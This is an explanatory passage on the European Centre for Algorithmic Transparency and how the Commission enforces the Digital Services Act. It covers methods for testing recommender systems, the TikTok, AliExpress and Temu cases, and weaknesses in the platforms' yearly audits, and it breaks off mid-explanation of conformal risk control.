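# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and the enforcement of the Digital Services Act

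## What ECAT is and the law it serves

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It opened in Seville in April 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 regulation of online platforms, and ECAT's staff give scientific and technical support to the Commission officials who enforce it against the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The staff also do their own research on how algorithmic systems affect society.

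The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022 and made the Commission the supervisor of companies whose ranking and moderation software few outsiders had examined. Within weeks the Commission announced a technical unit to help it judge whether that software met the new rules on risk, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022). The JRC's Seville site already housed AI Watch, an artificial intelligence observatory, and ten researchers from there were to be the first to join ECAT, according to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*. Alberto Pena Fernández, the engineer who has headed ECAT since 1 May 2023, also pointed to this expertise in an interview in Periódico Avenida and said that the local authorities wanted a technology cluster.

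Innovation Origins reported that the Commission planned for 30 experts. By late 2024 ECAT had 35 full-time staff, according to FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*. In *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas*, a May 2025 talk in Toledo, Pena Fernández put the number at 37, of 11 nationalities, in Seville, Ispra in northern Italy, and Brussels, but did not say how many worked at each site. A Joint Research Centre vacancy notice for a data scientist at ECAT lists the same three sites, though the original plan gave Ispra and Brussels a supporting role. Not all of the 37 are investigators. ECAT also advises on the EU's AI Act and works on technical standards for AI, and it has advertised separate posts for research and for inspections.

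### The Digital Services Act in outline

The DSA covers online services of every size, but its strictest duties fall on very large platforms. These are online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. (Official texts call the platforms VLOPs and the search engines VLOSEs.) At the end of 2025, 22 platforms and two search engines were designated, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

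The Commission added WhatsApp to the list in January 2026, and in August it added Roblox, Reddit and, as a search engine, ChatGPT, according to the law professor Steve Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users, according to Kitson (2026) in *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. Designation depends on counting users, and ECAT has helped to develop the method. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed.

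A designated company must assess its systemic risks every year. Article 34 defines these as harms that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service, and it names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

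Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. Under Article 37, it must hire an outside firm to audit its compliance once a year. The company must also give researchers access to data and explain its algorithms to regulators.

The company must also offer a version of its recommender system (the software that selects and orders what a user sees) that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives the example of a chronological feed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes a strict view of this duty. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that companies should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled feed. The guidelines also say that companies should stop collecting and processing personal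 data to profile a user while the non-profiled feed is on. An official with an ordinary account can check how a menu presents the two options, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether profiling has stopped, and a regulator needs engineers for this sort of question.

### The course of a case

A case usually starts with a request for information, which the Commission can make under Article 67, according to Radel-Cormann (2024) in *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*. For example, on 12 October 2023 the Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, questions about illegal content and disinformation after the Hamas attacks on Israel. Officials read the replies alongside X's risk assessment and transparency report, then opened formal proceedings under Article 66, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against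 X under the Digital Services Act*.

In its opening decision of 18 December 2023, the Commission set out five suspicions about X's assessment and reduction of systemic risks, its handling of users' notices about illegal content, the blue checkmarks it sold, its advertising archive, and researchers' access to public data. The October request was secret, so Fabbri, in *Governing Online Platforms After the Digital Services Act*, compared the decision with the Commission's press release about the request and found that the main concerns matched. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but it lets the Commission gather more evidence and ends national authorities' power to act on the suspected infringements. The law sets no deadline for finishing the proceedings.

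If the evidence supports its suspicions, the Commission issues preliminary findings, which formally state the suspected breach. The company can then inspect the Commission's file and reply. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on 24 October 2025 because it considered their procedures for giving researchers access to public data burdensome (CDE Almería, 2025).

After that a case can end in two ways. The company can in effect settle by offering commitments to change its practices, which the Commission can make legally binding. AliExpress took this route in June 2025. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, with orders to change and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add daily penalties. A ban is unlikely, because a court has to be involved and Peers describes the threshold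 as very high, essentially a refusal to remove illegal content.

From 2023 to the end of 2025 the Commission opened 19 formal proceedings but adopted only one non-compliance decision. In 2025 alone it sent more than 80 requests for information and issued seven preliminary findings. The decision, adopted in December 2025, fined X €120 million over its checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X's recommender systems remained under investigation, and in January 2026 the Commission widened that part of the case.

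### Investigative powers and the need for technical help

Articles 67 to 72 contain most of the tools for this work. Article 67 lets the Commission demand information, and Article 68 lets it interview people who agree to talk. Under Article 69 it can inspect a company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms, IT systems and handling of data. Article 70 allows interim measures in urgent cases, and Article 71 covers commitments. Under Article 72, which covers monitoring, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, require a company to keep documents, and appoint outside experts. It now uses some of these powers routinely. In *Parliamentary question* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the file, told the European Parliament that the Commission had issued data retention orders and held regulatory dialogues with companies, as well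 as requesting information.

The Commission needs technical help from its first letter to a company. A vague question about a ranking system is likely to get a vague answer, and FedScoop reports that ECAT helps to form the questions. Someone then has to judge whether the reply and the company's risk assessment describe how the system behaves, which may take an experiment. During an inspection, the Commission needs people who can follow an engineer's explanation and notice what is missing from it. If the company offers to change a recommender system, someone must be able to measure the change. ECAT's part in the early steps is documented in general terms, but the public record seldom shows who did the later work in a particular case.

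### Support and enforcement

These powers belong to the Commission, not to ECAT. DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, runs the investigations. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), in a JRC leaflet, describe ECAT as contributing expertise to a supervisory and enforcement role that is exclusively the Commission's. ECAT tests, analyses and advises, and DG CONNECT can send it requests. The Commission takes the decision in each case.

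The division between ECAT and DG CONNECT is harder to see in daily work. Fabbri pointed out in 2024 that ECAT had a team called "Algorithm inspections & DSA enforcement", while DG CONNECT was recruiting technology specialists with much the same profile as ECAT's inspectors. Fabbri interpreted ECAT's role as even including the on-site inspections. Fabbri complained that outsiders could not tell which part of the Commission selects the evidence, or how that evidence justifies opening a case.

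A Joint Research Centre recruitment notice for a data scientist reflects this overlap. The job included requesting information from platforms, taking part directly in investigations and producing evidence for possible use in infringement cases. So ECAT's staff can be closely involved in a case without having any formal say in its outcome. DG CONNECT also has its own technical specialists and contracts out some work, including on the transparency of recommender systems. A technical finding in a Commission press release may therefore not have come from ECAT, and outsiders can rarely check because much of the casework is confidential.

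### ECAT's three activities

In its mandate statement of 31 August, ECAT (2026) divides its work into three activities. The closest to enforcement is "Platform assessments and investigations". It includes inspections of algorithmic systems, for which the JRC has sought people with experience of auditing recommendation and moderation software. It also includes technical tests, such as experiments on whether a platform's measures against a risk have any effect. The remaining task is to advise on how regulators and researchers can get data securely. Pena Fernández cites a completed example of this work, ECAT's support for drafting the delegated act (a piece of secondary legislation) on researchers' access.

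Under "scientific research and foresight", ECAT studies the short- and long-term effects of algorithmic systems on society. One of its scientific officers, Arianna Sala, presented a review of reviews on social media and adolescents' mental health, according to ECAT's news pages. ECAT also identifies and measures systemic risks. In cybersecurity, for example, it has produced guidance on seven categories of risk and more than 40 scenarios. It also develops methods for making algorithms fairer and easier to hold to account. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests that this work includes benchmarks, user studies and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

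The third activity is "networking and community building". ECAT shares knowledge with outside specialists, for example at a research workshop it held in Seville in November 2025 (ECAT, 2025). It also aims to be a hub for research that uses data made available under the DSA, so it ran a session on data access at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, an academic meeting.

### What officials promised in 2023

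The language at the launch was bolder. In *DSA enforcement* (2023), its announcement of 18 April, the European Commission said ECAT's expertise was there "to ensure" that the platforms' algorithmic systems complied with the law. ECAT's staff would analyse algorithms, help examine the companies' transparency reports and risk assessments, and carry out inspections when the Commission required them. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, said the team would "look under the hood" of the platforms. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, spoke of opening the "black box" of their algorithms.

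The most quoted promise, that ECAT would find "smoking guns", appears in Fudzilla's *EU opens research unit to monitor big tech* (2023), a short news item published two days after that announcement, which does not include it. Fudzilla attributed the phrase to unnamed Commission officials and gave no source. The original is probably a report by the technology news site TechCrunch, because FedScoop credits TechCrunch with the expectation that ECAT would play a "major role", and Fudzilla uses the same two words. This match is only limited evidence. Because it doesn't show whether an official said "smoking guns" or a reporter supplied the phrase, it is a weak basis for holding the Commission to a promise.

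Pena Fernández, by contrast, spoke on the record in a 2023 interview with Periódico Avenida. He said ECAT would analyse the companies' risk assessments and, where necessary, go in and audit. If his staff found something wrong, they would use scientific methods to build the case and present it to the authorities. He also said the EU's Court of Justice might then punish the platform. That was a slip, because the Commission imposes the fines and the EU courts hear challenges to them.

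The current mandate is more modest. Inspections still "support" enforcement, but the stated aim of technical tests is to improve understanding of how the systems work, and the mandate does not mention building cases. However, the Joint Research Centre's recruitment notice for a data scientist offers applicants the chance to produce evidence that "could be used in formal infringement cases".

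## Testing a recommender system

Gathering evidence about a recommender system requires observing what it shows to different users. ECAT's staff may do this for the Commission, but audit firms and university researchers also examine the same systems. People often call all of this work "algorithmic auditing", which is confusing because the three groups answer to different people and their results have different consequences.

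### Audits, technical tests and outside studies

The DSA sets the questions for the yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditors mostly see what the platform shows them, such as policies, system settings, samples of code and managers' answers in interviews. They send the Commission a report with recommendations, and serious faults may lead to enforcement. The law does not fix how much proof an auditor needs. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's audit rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

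The Commission chooses what question a technical test should answer, even if the company would rather avoid it. Its investigators can observe the service from outside, as anyone can, and can also demand internal data. The results go into a confidential case file and may support preliminary findings and, eventually, a fine.

Outside researchers choose their own questions and usually work with what an ordinary user can see. Under Article 40 of the DSA, "vetted researchers" can also apply for access to data that platforms hold, if they belong to a research organisation and have a specific project on systemic risk. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes this as a form of outsider oversight. Researchers can publish their methods for others to check, but they cannot make a platform change anything. Amnesty International, for example,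 has researched TikTok's recommendations, most recently in France in 2025. It could only use the results to press the Commission to act, as it did in *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026).

### The main methods

A test account, or "sock puppet", is a fake user that follows a script for what to watch, like and skip, while the tester records what the platform recommends. Debbie Ging, a professor at Dublin City University, described such a study in a newsletter from ECAT (2024). Her team set up fake male accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Some looked for anti-feminist material and others only for ordinary "male-interest" videos, but all of them received toxic content within 26 minutes, and one received it within two. Toxic videos made up 61.5% of the recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. The team defined "toxic"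 broadly, to include far-right and conspiracy content as well as misogyny, and a narrower definition would have produced lower figures.

Test accounts let the tester change one thing at a time, but Solarova and colleagues note that small choices, such as the details of the account or the length of a session, can alter the conclusion. Platforms may also detect and ban the accounts. When researchers presented the method at an academic meeting, the audience wanted to know how to avoid this, according to *ECREA Workshop 2025*, a report by KInIT, the Slovak institute where Solarova and colleagues work.

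Real users can instead donate data by handing over their viewing histories or installing software that records their feeds. Some of this data comes from people who are depressed or fifteen years old, whom a script can only imitate. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a viewing history does not show what the person would have seen if they had behaved differently.

The company's own documents and data can fill some of these gaps, because platforms constantly run experiments on their users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which showed that a control group of about 10% of users had not been given design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show how well the changes worked on real people, which no outsider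 could measure. But a regulator has to know that such an experiment exists before it can ask for the results.

Inspecting a recommender system's code often reveals little on its own. Modern systems derive their rankings from data about behaviour, so an inspector who reads only the code can't tell what the system will show a particular teenager. Platforms also run many interconnected systems. Inspection works better for narrow questions, such as whether a system uses viewing time and how much weight that signal gets.

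Relying on a platform's own explanation of its recommendations is risky, because the explanation can be false. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons that TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether lingering on sad videos makes a recommender system show more of them. All the numbers in this example are invented. The investigator creates two accounts with the same age, country and type of phone. On account A, the investigator watches every video for five seconds. On account B, the investigator does the same, but watches sad videos to the end. After the first 200 videos on each account, the investigator counts the sad videos among the next 300, and finds 12 on account A (4%) and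 66 on account B (22%).

The gap is 18 percentage points. The videos are not independent draws, because each recommendation depends on what came before, and one chance event early on can change what an account is shown from then on. If they were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.04 × 0.96/300 + 0.22 × 0.78/300), or about 2.6 points, and chance could hardly explain a gap almost seven times as large. Because they are not, the relevant sample size is the number of accounts, which so far is one of each type. The investigator therefore runs 20 of each. If the A accounts now range from 2% to 7% and the B accounts from 15% to 28%, the investigator can safely conclude that lingering caused the increase, because nothing else differed systematically.

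This would still not show how many real people have a feed like account B's. It also would not show that the videos hurt anyone, because a script, not a person, watched them. Nor would it show a breach of the law, because most users want a feed that responds to their interests.

The investigator could then test a safeguard, the "not interested" button. The B accounts would tap it on every sad video but still watch each one to the end, which gives the system two contradictory signals. If the share of sad videos drops to 10% and then climbs back to 20%, the system is giving viewing time more weight than the button, which reduces sad videos only briefly.

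### The TikTok findings of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the Commission made a similar claim about a real platform, issuing preliminary findings against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed, a continuous stream of personalised videos. These were the fifth preliminary findings in proceedings that began on 19 February 2024, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform.

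Most of what outsiders know about the investigation's design comes from a briefing for journalists, which Martin reported. Officials said that investigators had studied about 20,000 videos, along with internal TikTok data and documents, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design experts. The investigators deliberately looked only at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. This choice was useful because it kept the case away from arguments about which videos TikTok should remove, but it also made harm harder to prove, since each video may be harmless on its own.

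The figure of 20,000 videos means little without the sampling method. A thousand videos from each of 20 accounts would support different conclusions than ten videos from each of 2,000 accounts. It is unclear from the officials' reported remarks whether the videos came from test accounts or real users, what share were about sadness or body image, or who classified them.

One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for claims about what the feed shows. However, the Commission also claims that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something. Investigators can infer this weighting from the system's behaviour, as in the invented example, but TikTok's internal documents would be a useful check.

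The Commission found that none of TikTok's main safeguards worked well enough. Its "dispersion" techniques, meant to diversify the feed, did not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appeared. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. In the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the claim about the button is only that using it "may not be enough to change the content feed".

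The Commission considers that TikTok needs to redesign the feed. For example, it suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the biggest change, because the feed would lose a signal that users give without having to state a preference. Officials said the investigation directly inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

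### From repetition to breach

The Commission's argument has several steps, which it helps to separate:

1. The feed recommends more of whatever a user watches or likes.
2. Some users therefore receive long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.
3. Such runs can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.
4. The damage stems partly from the design of the feed, so TikTok has to assess and reduce the risk.
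5. TikTok did not assess the risk adequately, and its safeguards are not effective.
6. TikTok has therefore breached Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

The easiest part to establish is that the feed follows behaviour. TikTok acknowledges in its own 2025 risk assessment that recommendations may narrow the range of what people see, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). What the behaviour means is more open to argument. The algorithm treats watching and liking as signs of interest, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people also like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise it later.

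Test accounts can show whether TikTok recommends long runs of similar videos, which one official described as "hundreds or even thousands of videos of the same kind of content". To measure how common these runs are among real users, the Commission would need TikTok's data or viewing histories donated by users.

The most difficult scientific step is showing that exposure causes harm. The Commission warns of sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction, lower self-esteem and worsening eating disorders, but no analysis of videos, however large, can establish these effects. People who already feel low may seek out sad videos, so a correlation between sad feeds and low mood would not show which causes the other. The psychologists and psychiatrists presumably dealt with this problem, but the Commission's public summary does not include their reasoning.

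The Commission may not need to prove that anyone was harmed, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. In its risk assessment, TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may adversely affect well-being even when the videos break no rules. This makes it hard for TikTok to argue that there was no risk to assess.

The public evidence against TikTok is strongest on the quality of its risk assessment and safeguards. Isola found that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". To support that rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so the removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video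 on the same theme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates. It may have given the Commission better evidence in confidence, but the Commission had internal data and still found the safeguards ineffective.

TikTok rejects the findings. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture. The spokesperson also said users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok is thus defending its safeguards and seems to dispute the Commission's account of how the feed works. Neither claim comes with figures, so outsiders can't yet weigh them against the Commission's evidence.

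### The February findings and other inquiries

The Commission had criticised the same recommender system nine months earlier, on different evidence. Its preliminary findings of 6 February 2026 concerned addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators used TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its replies to requests for information, the scientific literature, and interviews with experts, some of them in behavioural addiction. The notice mentions no test of the feed.

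Documents are enough to check some of the February claims. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Anyone who reads the risk assessment can check whether it includes those indicators. The claim that the design pushes users into "autopilot mode" depends more on general research, and TikTok can reply that studies of other apps or other users do not apply to it. The November case draws on direct observation of TikTok's videos, but linking those videos to harm requires the same kind of research. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

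Much less is public about X. In January 2026 the Commission extended its 2023 proceedings on X's recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic systems". In the same decision it opened proceedings over Grok, an AI system available on X, partly because of manipulated sexually explicit images. The Commission recorded both steps in its report on supervision costs but did not describe how it tests X's software. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but had not issued findings about them when the TikTok findings came out.

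### ECAT's part in these cases

No available source confirms that ECAT ran the TikTok tests. The Commission's February notice and its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* do not name ECAT, and neither does Martin's report of the officials' briefing. Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the November press release (IP/26/2361) mentions support from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, but none from ECAT.

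The best clue is ECAT's August 2024 newsletter, which reported that the team had spent the summer "contributing to case investigations" but did not name the cases. In the same issue, Astrid Bertrand, a specialist in human-computer interaction who had joined that year, described gathering scientific evidence on social media addiction, particularly on design features and ways to change them. She was also working on recommender systems and on self-harm risks that algorithms create. The TikTok proceedings were then six months old, and these subjects closely match the later findings.

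ECAT therefore probably contributed something, most plausibly to the review of research behind the February findings. The evidence that it collected the 20,000 videos is much weaker. The newsletter also advertised a tender for outside help with "evidence gathering" for DSA case teams, so a contractor could have collected them. ECAT's other publicity does not clarify its role. *The time of the Wild West on social media is over* (2024), ECAT's notice about a press interview with its deputy head, Yves Punie, describes support for the DSA in general terms. The ten latest items on ECAT's news page in November 2026 concerned research and events, including an award for its researchers at a leading conference on recommender systems, and none mentioned the TikTok or X cases.

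### Why the Commission keeps its methods secret

Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing "amongst the world's most advanced investigatory infrastructures". They would not describe the tests, because platforms could then game them. For example, if TikTok knew how the Commission's test accounts behaved, it could recognise them and give them a more varied feed than ordinary users get, so the tests would show an improvement that those users had not experienced.

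But secrecy prevents outside researchers from repeating the Commission's work or finding its mistakes. The result in the invented example depends heavily on the number of accounts, the definition of a sad video and the normal variation between identical accounts, and researchers would need to know these details. TikTok's access to the file provides some check, but TikTok has an obvious interest in the result, and its lawyers cannot replace independent scientists.

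Isola argues that the findings have implications for every very large platform with a similar feed, but those platforms cannot tell what level of repetition the Commission would accept. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie noted that TikTok was told to test its algorithm regularly without being told how. The group suggested an independent audit with openly documented results.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would identify active test accounts. The sample size, the rules for classifying videos and the error rates would help a platform much less in spotting a test, so the Commission could publish them when it makes a final decision, if not before.

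### What is wrong with the independent audits

The platforms' yearly audits may not catch these problems. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024, focusing on how auditors checked the rules on transparent recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising that uses sensitive data. Auditors checked identical requirements in different ways and reached different outcomes, and their checks lacked technical depth.

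The researchers trace much of this to the auditors' professional habits. The audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work that grew out of financial auditing. Auditors using it inspect records, watch a procedure, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat a control to see if it works. These techniques suit an accounting system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender system changes with its users, so a check at one moment shows much less. The DSA adds to the problem by requiring platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations without defining the term, so each auditor has to choose a benchmark.

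An auditor who depends on a platform for fees may hesitate to criticise it, a problem that researchers call audit capture. Some audit firms also rely heavily on data that the platform reports about itself. Before the first reports came out, Terzis and colleagues expected traditional audit firms to dominate the new market and feared that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines would keep auditors from using more ambitious methods. The first reports bear out at least their concern about methods.

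Solarova and colleagues want audits to include simulated users, and use the ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling as an example. Test accounts suit this question well because an auditor could create several with the same declared age, give them different interests and check whether the adverts match those interests. They are less suited to studying rabbit holes, where the concern is how repeated exposure affects people. The researchers cite work showing that testing inputs and outputs cannot detect many of the harms that emerge from patterns of exposure, and that large studies with real users can reveal them.

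Simulated users would not remove the financial conflict of interest either, since an audit firm that depends on a platform could still choose scripts that are unlikely to expose problems. The paper points to neglected alternatives that address this conflict, such as rotating audit firms, publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial audits. It also warns that rigid standards might not suit platforms that differ from one another and keep changing. A reasonable compromise would be to require a few common tests, so that results are comparable across platforms, and let auditors add their own.

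## Systemic risk in company assessments and in ECAT's research

The Commission's case against TikTok is partly about poor risk assessment, and the same complaint led it to fine Temu and AliExpress in 2026. Those two companies run marketplaces, where a harm such as a charger catching fire is more tangible than the effect of watching a long series of sad videos, and the danger is there whoever the buyer is.

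### What makes a risk systemic

Article 34, as quoted by Peers, requires a very large platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks. The article covers four groups of harms, which have different thresholds. The spread of illegal content counts even if it hurts no one, while harm to someone's physical or mental well-being has to be serious.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA. A company that misjudges a risk will probably choose the wrong measures. But assessing and reducing risks are separate duties, and the Commission can fine a company for a bad assessment alone.

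A single listing for an unsafe toy is illegal content, which anyone can report and the marketplace can remove. The risk is systemic if the toy keeps reappearing under other sellers' names, or if the recommender system shows it to thousands of shoppers before a moderator sees it. A systemic risk does not have to involve illegal content, as the TikTok case shows.

This makes systemic risk hard to measure, because counting removals is not enough. In an invented example, two marketplaces each host 1,000 illegal products, and each product gets 50 views a day. Both marketplaces eventually remove them all, so both can report a removal rate of 100%. But the first takes one day, during which its illegal products get 50,000 views, while the second takes three weeks, during which they get 1,050,000.

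Real marketplaces also don't know how many illegal products they have missed. If removals go up, moderation may have improved, or sellers may be listing more illegal goods. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of listings by hand, or buy the goods and test them. Other risks don't involve anything as concrete to sample. The DSA requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but provides no scale for comparing risks as different as counterfeit handbags and election manipulation.

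The Board and the Commission publish a yearly report on these risks. The first listed many dangers but judged the platforms' measures effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, which called the conclusions "accommodating". The second, published on 1 July 2026, found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed, as Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. This finding weakens the first report's verdict, since a company is unlikely to have effective measures against a risk it has not noticed.

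### The AliExpress decision

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, €550 million for breaching both articles. It was the third fine under the DSA and the largest at the time. AliExpress had 193 million European users in 2025, according to Jahangir.

The Commission started from AliExpress's own risk assessments for 2023 and 2024. It concluded that the company had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. Such an overestimate can make a small team of moderators seem sufficient, because the software appears to leave them little to review. AliExpress had not properly examined whether it had enough moderators, so it did not realistically account for each moderator's workload.

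Some sellers took advantage of AliExpress having too few staff to check product categories before listings went live. They deliberately put products in the wrong category, where the requirements were more lenient. Sellers also got around the "brand authorisation" system, which was meant to keep out counterfeits. Shops that AliExpress had penalised for selling illegal goods could stay active.

AliExpress's assessment had only one quantitative indicator, which the Commission found did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in similar form. The public account does not identify the indicator. An EU official said that millions of products reappeared, according to Premium Beauty News' *After Temu, EU sanctions AliExpress*.

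The company had also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and advertising made the problem worse. In tests, the Commission's staff found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before effectively removing them. Some products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, so the recommender system had plenty of time to promote them. These tests are the most direct evidence in the case, but the Commission's public account refers only to "many" products and a "high volume". It does not include the number of products tested or the share that were illegal, so outsiders cannot tell how far AliExpress's own estimate was from the truth.

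AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and told Jahangir that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework and the significant, proactive enhancements" it had made. *AliExpress says it will appeal record €550m EU fine* (Tar, 2026) reports that the company said it would appeal and argued that the fine did not reflect the voluntary commitments it had made during the investigation.

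The company's argument about the amount of the fine is weak. The EU official put Alibaba's worldwide turnover at €122 billion, so the 6% ceiling would be about €7.3 billion, while the fine is about 0.45% of turnover. The Commission also counted the DSA's newness in the company's favour.

The point about the commitments is better. In June 2025 the Commission made binding a set of commitments that included better detection of illegal products such as medicines and food supplements, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. On the same day it preliminarily found systemic failures in the company's moderation. Jahangir reports that the Commission later found that the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. But they provided for an independent Monitoring Trustee who would report to the Commission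 every year, so it is unclear what further verification the Commission wanted. However, commitments made in June 2025 could not undo earlier breaches, and the Commission based the fine on a period that lasted at least until that month.

### What happens after a fine

AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan for fixing its assessment and its measures. The Board then has a month to give an opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide and set a deadline for carrying out the plan. Laranjeira (2026), in *Explicador. AliExpress na mira de Bruxelas*, noted on 20 October that the deadline was that day. No available source confirms that AliExpress submitted the plan or reports an opinion from the Board. If the plan arrived on the last day, the Commission's decision is due around 20 December.

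The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. When X submitted its plan after the December 2025 fine, the Board was concerned that some measures were insufficient. The Commission asked for clarifications and then accepted the plan in July 2026.

The Commission's case against Temu, another Chinese marketplace, is further along. The Commission fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026 for its risk assessment alone, because the company relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). On 26 October the Commission backed Temu's action plan, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

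The evidence against Temu included a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers bought and examined products. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The Commission describes the chargers as "selected", so the failure rate may not hold for chargers on Temu in general. The results are still good evidence against Temu's assessment, which had not drawn on product tests.

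The Commission does not mention ECAT in its account of either case. An independent testing organisation did the mystery shopping in the Temu case. The Commission credits the AliExpress tests to its "services", which can mean any of its departments, including the JRC, so either ECAT or DG CONNECT's own specialists could have run them.

### ECAT's own research

ECAT's research is easier to document than its casework, because the staff publish it. Much of the recent work is about children and teenagers.

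The review of reviews that Arianna Sala presented, on social media and adolescents' mental health, is an umbrella review. It compares the conclusions of existing reviews, each of which combines many studies. This is a quick way to cover a large and contentious literature, but it has well-known weaknesses. If five reviews all include the same survey, that survey can count five times, and if most of the original studies are correlational, combining them cannot establish causation. "Social media use" can also mean anything from messaging friends to watching strangers' videos. Such a review can help to show that a risk is foreseeable, which matters under Article 34, but it cannot show how one company's feed affects its users.

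A 2025 paper on recommender systems, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, addresses the narrower problem of how to guarantee that users see few recommendations they do not want. The paper won the prize for best full paper at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems, and ECAT (2025) announced it as a win for its scientists, who worked on it with others. ACM RecSys' *RecSys Best Paper Awards* lists six authors, and the first, Giovanni De Toni, works at FBK, an Italian research institute. According to FBK's *Brand new award MobS unit*, the paper's method is the first that can demonstrably limit unwanted recommendations using only yes-or-no feedback from users.

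The method relies on a statistical technique called conformal risk control. In its standard form, it works like this:

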